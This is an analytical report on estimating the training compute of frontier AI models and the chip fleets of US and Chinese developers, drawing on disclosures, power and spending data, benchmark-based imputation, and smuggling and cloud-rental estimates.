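| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ |

### Work that the estimates miss

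All the figures in the table are for pre-training. V3's full training, including context extension and post-training, took 2.788 million chip-hours, only 5 percent more than pre-training alone, so the pre-training formula covers nearly all of the final run. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, about two and a half hours on the cluster.

That is less likely to be true of the 2026 models. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them. In this last stage the single model writes text and the specialists assess it, so they have to process the text too. Moonshot did something similar for K3. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company trained nine teacher models, covering three subject areas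 at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. K3's training and evaluation also used 51.2 million sandboxes, temporary virtual machines in which the model can practice tasks. Converting any of this into FLOP requires knowing how much text the models wrote and read. Leaving out post-training would shift the estimated lead by three months or slightly more if it took half as much compute as pre-training, and by five or six months if it took the same amount.

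**Failed and repeated work.** DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version while training V3. During V4's training, the error sometimes jumped suddenly, and DeepSeek had to return to an earlier version and train again from there. The token count leaves out this repeated work. Chip-hours include it if the developer reports all the time the cluster was running. Neither method covers abandoned runs unless the developer reports them. V3's published chip-hours also exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, which belong to R&D compute.

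**Synthetic data and teachers.** DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to write examples for V3's post-training, and trained expert models for particular subjects to generate data for V3. The operation count for V3 leaves out the compute used to train these models and write their examples. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training are very unlikely to include all of it.

Adding a teacher model's full compute to its student's can count some of the same training twice. DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model (V3 after pre-training), and Epoch AI includes a base model's compute in the total for any model built on it. Most of its estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 is therefore V3's pre-training. The remainder is about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but because the 4 is rounded, it could be from 0.2 to 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the internal R1 that taught V3 came from the same base model, adding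 R1's full compute to V3's would count the pre-training twice.

If the teacher model belongs to another company, the student benefits from compute that its developer never had. An analyst should therefore report the teacher's compute separately and say whether the total includes it.

### How an error in compute becomes an error in months

The conversion from a ratio to a lead also works for errors. If an estimate of one developer's compute is wrong by a factor *k*, the lead is wrong by

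$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{months},$$

where *g* is again the growth factor. For a factor of two, this gives the same five or six months as before, whatever the size of the gap (5.6 months at 4.4-fold growth, the rate Epoch AI gives for AI models since 2010). Overestimating the follower's compute makes the lead look too short, and overestimating the leader's makes it look too long.

If the estimated compute ratio is 10 but could be off by a factor of two either way, the true ratio is between 5 and 20. If training compute grows fivefold per year, the lead is then between 12 and 22 months, with a central estimate of 17.

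Epoch AI labels its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, and gives each label a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. An estimate based on published parameter and token counts, like the one for V3, would normally count as confident.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Shift at fivefold growth | Shift at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 8 months | 10 months |
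| Likely | 10 times either way | 17 months | 20 months |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 26 months | 30 months |

The ranges are coarse, and a factor of three in either direction seems too wide for V3's pre-training, where the largest known omission is the 14 percent for attention. But the uncertainty of a comparison between two developers depends mostly on the less certain estimate. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about half of Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ratio that would convert to five or six months. However, OpenAI never published GPT-4's details, and Epoch AI uses its own GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate. The comparison is uncertain by more than two years in either direction, so it cannot establish which run was larger.

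If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they partly offset each other. Two estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of three give a ratio accurate to within a factor of about 4.7, assuming the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. That uncertainty corresponds to 12 to 13 months of lead either way, compared with 16 to 19 if both errors were at their limits and pushed the ratio in the same direction. Errors that affect both developers equally cancel out, so the ratio is still correct if the formula misses 14 percent of the arithmetic for both models. Using the same method for both developers is therefore better, even when a more detailed calculation is possible for one of them.

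## Estimating the compute of developers that publish little

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours for their main models, so analysts cannot repeat the two calculations that worked for DeepSeek-V3. The better evidence is usually about a developer's whole fleet of chips, because power supplies, cloud bills and buildings are harder to keep secret than the details of a training run.

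### How much is missing

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Thirty-five were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's weights, and all of these had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no estimate, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Costa selected the systems and did not attempt a census, so the exact proportions mean little.

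This year's closed models lack compute figures, so an analyst who drops every model without one will compare this year's open models with closed models from 2025 or earlier. That makes the open developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

Documentation of open models is also incomplete. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 entries for open models against 24 disclosure requirements, and only two met the requirement on compute used in final training. This is consistent with Costa's 35 out of 35, because the requirement is much stricter than what an estimate needs. Some reports failed it even though they gave chip-hours or a compute budget. An analyst can make a rough operation count from the number of active parameters, which can be found from the downloaded model, and the amount of training data, which 37 of the 41 entries reported adequately.

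Open developers have also become less forthcoming about compute. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found ten cases where the later release no longer met a compute requirement and six where it newly met one. DeepSeek's score across all 24 requirements fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash.

### OpenAI: from electricity to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported this capacity in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into a number of chips.

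1. Decide what the 1.9 GW measures. It most likely means the power that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI allows a 10 percent chance that it also covers cooling and other building loads, in which case the equipment's share is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. With further allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, the median comes to 1,950 megawatts (MW).
2. Divide the power among types of chip. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time. It shifts the sales by half a quarter to two quarters, because chips take time to install.
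3. Divide each type's power by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, about 2,090.
4. Restate the chips as H100-equivalents. A GB200 counts as 2.53.

The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same 1,950 MW would power 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and 2.36 million if they were all GB200s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which is why OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electricity use roughly tripled.

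Cloud spending offers a separate check:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{spending per year}}{\text{price per H100-equivalent-hour} \times 8760},$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The spending has to be the yearly rate on the date in question. The $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 was more than double its 2024 total, so by December 2025 it was spending faster than the annual figure suggests. Epoch AI estimated the year-end rate from that growth and arrived at 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

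This agreement is evidence, unlike the match between the two methods for DeepSeek-V3, because one method starts from power and the other from spending. The estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates.

### Anthropic: a rival's memo and a building site

Anthropic has disclosed no comparable series, so Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI was promoting its own lead in compute, which gave it a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI therefore treats anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW as plausible.

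Nvidia's sales cannot be used to estimate Anthropic's mix of chips, because Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUs. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest of the fleet about 977. If Trainium2 takes roughly half the power, the average is 865, and multiplying by 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

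Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill suggests a fleet smaller than the low end of Epoch AI's interval. The bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, which would pay for about 730,000 H100-equivalents at the same price per unit of compute. This estimate may be too low because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less per unit by using Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. The memo and the reported bill may also count different things.

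Data center evidence fits the memo better. Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, including the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, that campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. An Amazon site in Mississippi, with another 200,000 or so, probably serves Anthropic as well. If Anthropic's total were only 730,000, those two sites would leave about 60,000 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs that it rents in large numbers.

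The estimates for the two companies differ slightly in what they cover. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes the compute that runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, because Anthropic pays for it. This compute is roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the equivalent compute at Microsoft. OpenAI had 1.46 times Anthropic's compute, based on the published medians. Removing the cloud services' tenth from Anthropic's total raises the ratio to 1.6. Keeping it and adding the equivalent Microsoft compute to OpenAI's total could raise the ratio to 1.8.

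### Google DeepMind and Meta: dividing up a parent company's chips

Google and Meta own most of their chips, and chipmakers' sales give a fair idea of how many they own. It is harder to work out how many of those chips each company's AI lab gets.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while part of the other half runs advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, which is 46 percent overall, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

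Other evidence is hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind used about 40 percent of Google's total compute. Adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers could bring the share above 50 percent, which would leave nothing for Google's other internal uses.

The same problem arises with Meta, whose systems for choosing which posts and advertisements users see are also large and very profitable AI models. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but core business spending includes things other than AI. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's working chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, with a range from a third to four-fifths, but calls this estimate "vibe-sy".

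Compute is easier to estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, because nearly all its chips were in two data centers near Memphis that its parent company, SpaceX, described in stock-market filings.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
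| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Filings and known sites |

Epoch AI announced these figures in September 2026, though its documentation gives a slightly higher one for SpaceXAI (635,000). The figures are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, although their intervals also overlap. If the errors in those two estimates were independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there would be about a one-in-twelve chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI also bases its confidence on fundraising, since OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money than Anthropic.

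The order may have changed since. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data center, which moves about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI's fleet to Anthropic's. Anthropic also rents part of the newer site, and pays $1.25 billion a month for both. Google has arranged to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October. An analyst who assigned chips to their owners would now credit SpaceXAI with a large amount of compute that its competitors are using.

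### One closed training run: chips, time and cost

A fleet estimate only sets an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run. An analyst can sometimes estimate the run itself by using the chip-time formula with rumored inputs. Transformer reported that leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis suggests OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. In 95 days at peak speed, those chips could have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A utilization of one-third gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

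The range is wide when both the number of chips and the training time are uncertain. Epoch AI used a range of cluster sizes and durations to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5's training run. At 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, these give between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle case, 65,000 chips for 120 days, gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Executives' remarks about cost can also help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. "A few" could also mean two or five, and Amodei did not say which costs the figure includes.

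### Working backwards from test scores

When there is no usable evidence about hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models for which both are known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. This method gave 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

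Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 percent interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

The curves overestimate the training compute of any model that gets good scores from little compute, because they count the effect of its better algorithms as extra compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also chose not to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and had probably benefited from newer methods.

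Estimates based on scores can also be too low. The same list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the 2.7 × 10²⁶ estimated from its hardware. A huge training run that brought little improvement can result in the same score as a modest one, so the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Reasoning models are a further problem, because the extra computing they do while answering raises their scores without additional training. Epoch AI says it cannot estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 or o3 from their scores, so its speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 must have some other basis. That figure is close to the one for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The o1 figure may therefore be largely an estimate for the underlying model.

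The compute for o1's reasoning training would then need to be added. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* suggests DeepSeek's R1 as a starting point, since its scores were very similar to o1's. R1's reasoning training took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth as much as pre-training its base model. Reasoning training would add less than 2 percent to o1's total if it took as many FLOP as R1's, or 20 percent if it took the same share of pre-training compute. Either addition is far smaller than the uncertainty about the underlying model. But o1 probably differs from R1 in size, and OpenAI may have used far more reasoning training than DeepSeek did.

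Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores cannot be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores. Models with such estimates fall close to the fitted curve by construction, so including them makes the relationship look stronger than the evidence warrants. Similarly, if an analyst estimates the leading developer's compute from its benchmark scores and then finds that its lead in compute matches its lead in scores, the match is partly a product of the method.

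Epoch AI labels imputed figures in its database and tells users to exclude them from such analyses. Some cases are less clear. Inflection, an American developer, said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which works out to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10²⁵, the reported figure for Inflection-2, because the newer model did better on benchmarks. An analyst should therefore read the notes on a closed model as well as the label.

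Few models have the data needed for a test of this kind. In Costa's audit, only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which the research organization METR defines as the length of task a model can complete half the time. All seven were closed, and Costa took their compute figures largely from Epoch AI.

### Price and speed

A model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic per token, so on the same chips it tends to be slower and more expensive to run. If a new model costs twice as much per token as its predecessor, an analyst might guess it has twice as many active parameters. If its developer also doubled the training data, as developers often do for larger models, the 6 × *N* × *D* formula gives four times the compute.

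Each step of this argument is weak. Prices include a profit margin that the developer can change, and newer chips lower the cost of running a model of any size. The estimate of training data also depends on the estimate of model size, so an error of a factor of two in the number of parameters becomes a factor of four in the compute.

Speed depends on a model's design as well as its size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists measurements from September 2026 of how long models take to begin answering prompts of different lengths. For two versions of GPT-5.6, the delay grew with the square of the prompt's length, but for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 it grew nearly in proportion to length. A slow response to a long prompt may therefore reflect how the model handles attention rather than how many parameters it has.

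### Grok 4 and Claude Mythos

Grok 4 has the largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's earlier model, Grok-3, was the first in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, have talked openly about their hardware, which makes their models easier to estimate than most closed ones. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year after its release. However, larger runs may be missing from the data, because few closed models from 2026 have an estimate and other developers had much larger fleets by then.

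Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an obvious candidate for a larger run. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, and the figures in circulation are guesses from internet forums. Most guesses for the first version, announced in 2026, range from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, usually summarized as "about 10²⁷".

The guesses start from Anthropic's supply of chips. One assumes the run used a third of about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier for three months, at 30 percent of their peak speed. Another assumes the equivalent of 300,000 Trainium2 chips for the same length of time, at 40 percent. The table gives the training compute for both over 90 days, along with some variations. One variation replaces the 500,000 chips with Epoch AI's count of 700,000 for the Indiana campus. The others use the 17 percent of 8-bit peak speed that DeepSeek achieved with V3.

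| Trainium2 chips in the run | Share of 8-bit peak speed | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 167,000 (a third of 500,000) | 30% | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 233,000 (a third of 700,000) | 30% | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 300,000 | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 167,000 | 17% | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 300,000 | 17% | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The forum guesses multiply the chips' 8-bit peak by utilization rates typical of 16-bit training, so they may be too high by a factor of about two, as with V3. Anthropic may have used its chips more efficiently than DeepSeek did, but there is no public evidence that it did.

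Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was large enough for any of these runs. The largest needs the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, a sixth of that fleet. This makes the guesses plausible but doesn't confirm them, since OpenAI also had enough compute for a larger GPT-5 run and decided against it. The forum guesses don't support one another either, because they all start from the same chips and differ only in what they assume about how the chips were used. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of four, or about a year of lead, and some put Mythos below Grok 4.

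## Why estimates for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers vary so widely

DeepSeek has documented its training runs about as well as any developer, but nobody outside the company knows how many chips it has. Analysts who use its published figures will get nearly the same compute for DeepSeek-V3, but their estimates of its chip fleet can differ by a factor of ten. Much of the public argument about DeepSeek began when people compared the cost of one run with other companies' fleets or yearly budgets. Fleet estimates for other Chinese developers are uncertain too, because much of China's compute consists of smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, or domestic chips that few outsiders have tested.

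### What $5.6 million and $294,000 cover

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying the run's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 per hour. The company used its own cluster, so the figure estimates what renting the same chip time would have cost rather than what it spent. Like the chip-hours, the figure covers only the final run. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the cost of serving users.

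DeepSeek's cost figure for R1 covers even less. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which is 147,000 H800-hours at the same price of $2 an hour. That covers the reinforcement learning and the generation of training examples, but not the base model, which DeepSeek had already trained for V3. A developer starting without a base model would need about $5.9 million of chip time in total.

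Epoch AI's older estimate of roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reasoning training also looks too high given the chip-hours. H800s running at full 16-bit speed could perform only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 chip-hours, and reinforcement learning usually achieves a fifth of full speed or less. Even if DeepSeek did all the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, the estimate was probably about three times too high.

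OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly 900 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Most of that ratio comes from comparing a year of research with a single run. It is fairer to compare final runs. GPT-4.5's cost about $370 million in Epoch AI's middle case, about 66 times as much as V3's.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Days later, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but that only about 10,000 of them were H100s. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, and the rest were mostly H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export controls.

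ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the country's chips by source, counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100. By that conversion, SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hopper chips come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang's version implies. That difference alone corresponds to five or six months of lead.

SemiAnalysis tracks chips through the supply chain and sells the data. It published the mix of chips in its count for DeepSeek but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the count. Parts of the count are plausible. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their export to China in October 2023. The 10,000 that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek would be about 9 percent of those.

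The published runs suggest a much smaller fleet than SemiAnalysis estimates. V3 and R1 together took 2.9 million chip-hours. If final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, its R&D would have needed 12 to 29 million chip-hours in total. About 1,300 to 3,300 H800s could supply that in a year. The true number cannot be much below 2,048, the size of V3's cluster, which narrows the range to about 2,000 to 3,300. SemiAnalysis's estimate is 7 to 12 times that.

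Both figures could be right. DeepSeek trained other models in the same period and served a growing number of users. High-Flyer used some of the chips, and some of the H20s may have been on order. But an analyst who had only one figure would badly misjudge the uncertainty, since a factor of 7 to 12 equals 15 to 22 months of growth at four- to fivefold a year.

Statements from US officials, Nvidia and DeepSeek have not settled the matter, because none gives a total for DeepSeek's chips. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which the United States does not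 allow China to buy. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and it acknowledged in the material published with the *Nature* paper that it also owns A100s.

### Pilz and Khan's estimates

The most recent estimates come from Pilz and Khan (2026), in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published in December. They project that the top five US developers will have on average ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. At the growth rates for frontier training runs, a ratio of 10 converts to 17 to 20 months, and the interval runs from 13 to 25 months. (Fleets grow more slowly than training runs, so a growth factor for fleets would give a longer lead.)

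| Developer | B300-equivalents | Range | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 20,000–64,000 | 90,000 |
| ByteDance's Seed | 350,000 | 180,000–690,000 | 900,000 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a B300 has about two and a half times the 8-bit speed of an H100. DeepSeek's 35,000 chips represent more than three times as much computing power as the 50,000 in SemiAnalysis's older estimate.

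Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company, has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek in these estimates. That difference is as large as the average gap between the two countries' top five developers. An analyst who uses DeepSeek to represent Chinese developers will estimate a lead about a year and a half longer than one who uses Seed. DeepSeek is famous for its models and its openness, so its fame is a poor guide to how much compute it has.

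Pilz and Khan favor policies that would widen the US lead, as their title makes clear. Their estimates of smuggling and foreign rental deserve close scrutiny, because high estimates of either strengthen the case for tighter controls and the evidence on these two leaves the most room for judgment. Their policy views alone are no reason to reject their numbers.

### Four sources of compute

ChinaTalk's count divides the compute available to Chinese companies into four parts. All the figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges.

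| Source | Estimate | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The range for the total is too wide to be a true 90 percent interval, apparently because ChinaTalk added up the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

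A companion article estimated demand, meaning how many chips China would need to train and serve its models. It also arrived at 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that both estimates were on the right track. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand estimate depends on an assumed utilization rate. ChinaTalk's calculation first gives a minimum of 558,000 chips, including a training cluster of about 128,000. It reaches 2.8 million by assuming that China's chips as a whole are only 20 percent utilized, a figure based on conversations and others' proposals. At 40 percent, the result would be 1.4 million.

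A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

### Smuggled chips

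Nobody reports smuggled chips, so analysts infer their number from court cases, prices and trade records. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, a ChinaTalk simulation initially estimated 240,000 H100-equivalents. A criminal case alleging that executives of the server maker Supermicro plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China then raised that estimate by 30 percent, to 312,000.

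Epoch AI uses two kinds of evidence to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China. Diversion evidence concerns how chips leave the legitimate supply chain. For example, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Resale evidence concerns the vendors inside China and how much they sell. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so Epoch AI can estimate the total separately from each kind of evidence.

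SemiAnalysis's figure is much higher than ChinaTalk's. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Using the power needs per chip given earlier, that would be about 1.0 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. ChinaTalk's figure is 452,000, but it stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis's dates from December 2026.

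The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is trade data. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that most of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export.

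Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At a list price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, that sum would buy 160,000 chips, or roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. The public records therefore account for less than half of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm believes that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

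Black-market prices give some indication of supply. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that B300 servers were selling in China for about 7 million yuan ($1 million), nearly double the US list price. In late 2025 they had cost around 4 million yuan, close to the list price, which suggests that smugglers were then meeting most of the demand. The Next Web attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling, but that is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's trade data, in which the expensive shipments surged in 2026. Demand may instead have grown faster than smuggling.

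### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers abroad. This was largely legal until November 2026. In ChinaTalk's count, rented chips are the largest of the four sources, at a little over a third of the total, and add 56 percent to the chips inside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) finds similarly that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding over 60 percent to China's compute.

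Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes one of the known projects, in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, which should give ByteDance about 36,000 B200s. That is around 90,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Pilz and Khan estimate for all of DeepSeek. Much less is known about the many smaller cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

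Long-distance communication delays don't seem to be a serious obstacle to using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cites them as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can do so. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can all be in the same building, and it matters little if the researchers are a continent away. A reader made the same objection to ChinaTalk's argument and suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. ByteDance also says it plans to use the Malaysian chips for research and development. Estimates of R&D compute should therefore include rented chips.

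Rental also makes national comparisons ambiguous. The United States has about 11 times as much AI compute as China if chips are counted by location, and about 8 times as much if they are counted by user. That difference changes the estimated lead by two to three months. The effect is larger when ChinaTalk's numbers are compared with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the world then has ten times as much compute as China by location, but only six times as much by user. Counting by user is better for judging what developers can train, while counting by location is more useful for estimating how much compute China would keep if foreign governments cut off its access to chips abroad.

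### Domestic chips

Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supply the rest. These companies' reports make the number of chips fairly easy to estimate, but the chips' useful output is less certain. A 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 based on its stated peak speed, and ChinaTalk notes that independent testers have not confirmed what Huawei's hardware and software can do.

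Poor software lowers utilization, which counts in H100-equivalents don't include. If Nvidia chips reached the 35 percent utilization that DeepSeek achieved with V3 and domestic chips reached only 20 percent, ChinaTalk's 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents would do the work of about 520,000. This would put China as a whole about a month further behind, but a developer that had only domestic chips would be four or five months further behind than its chip count implied.

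According to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Some less prominent developers are exceptions. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. It also examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own compute.

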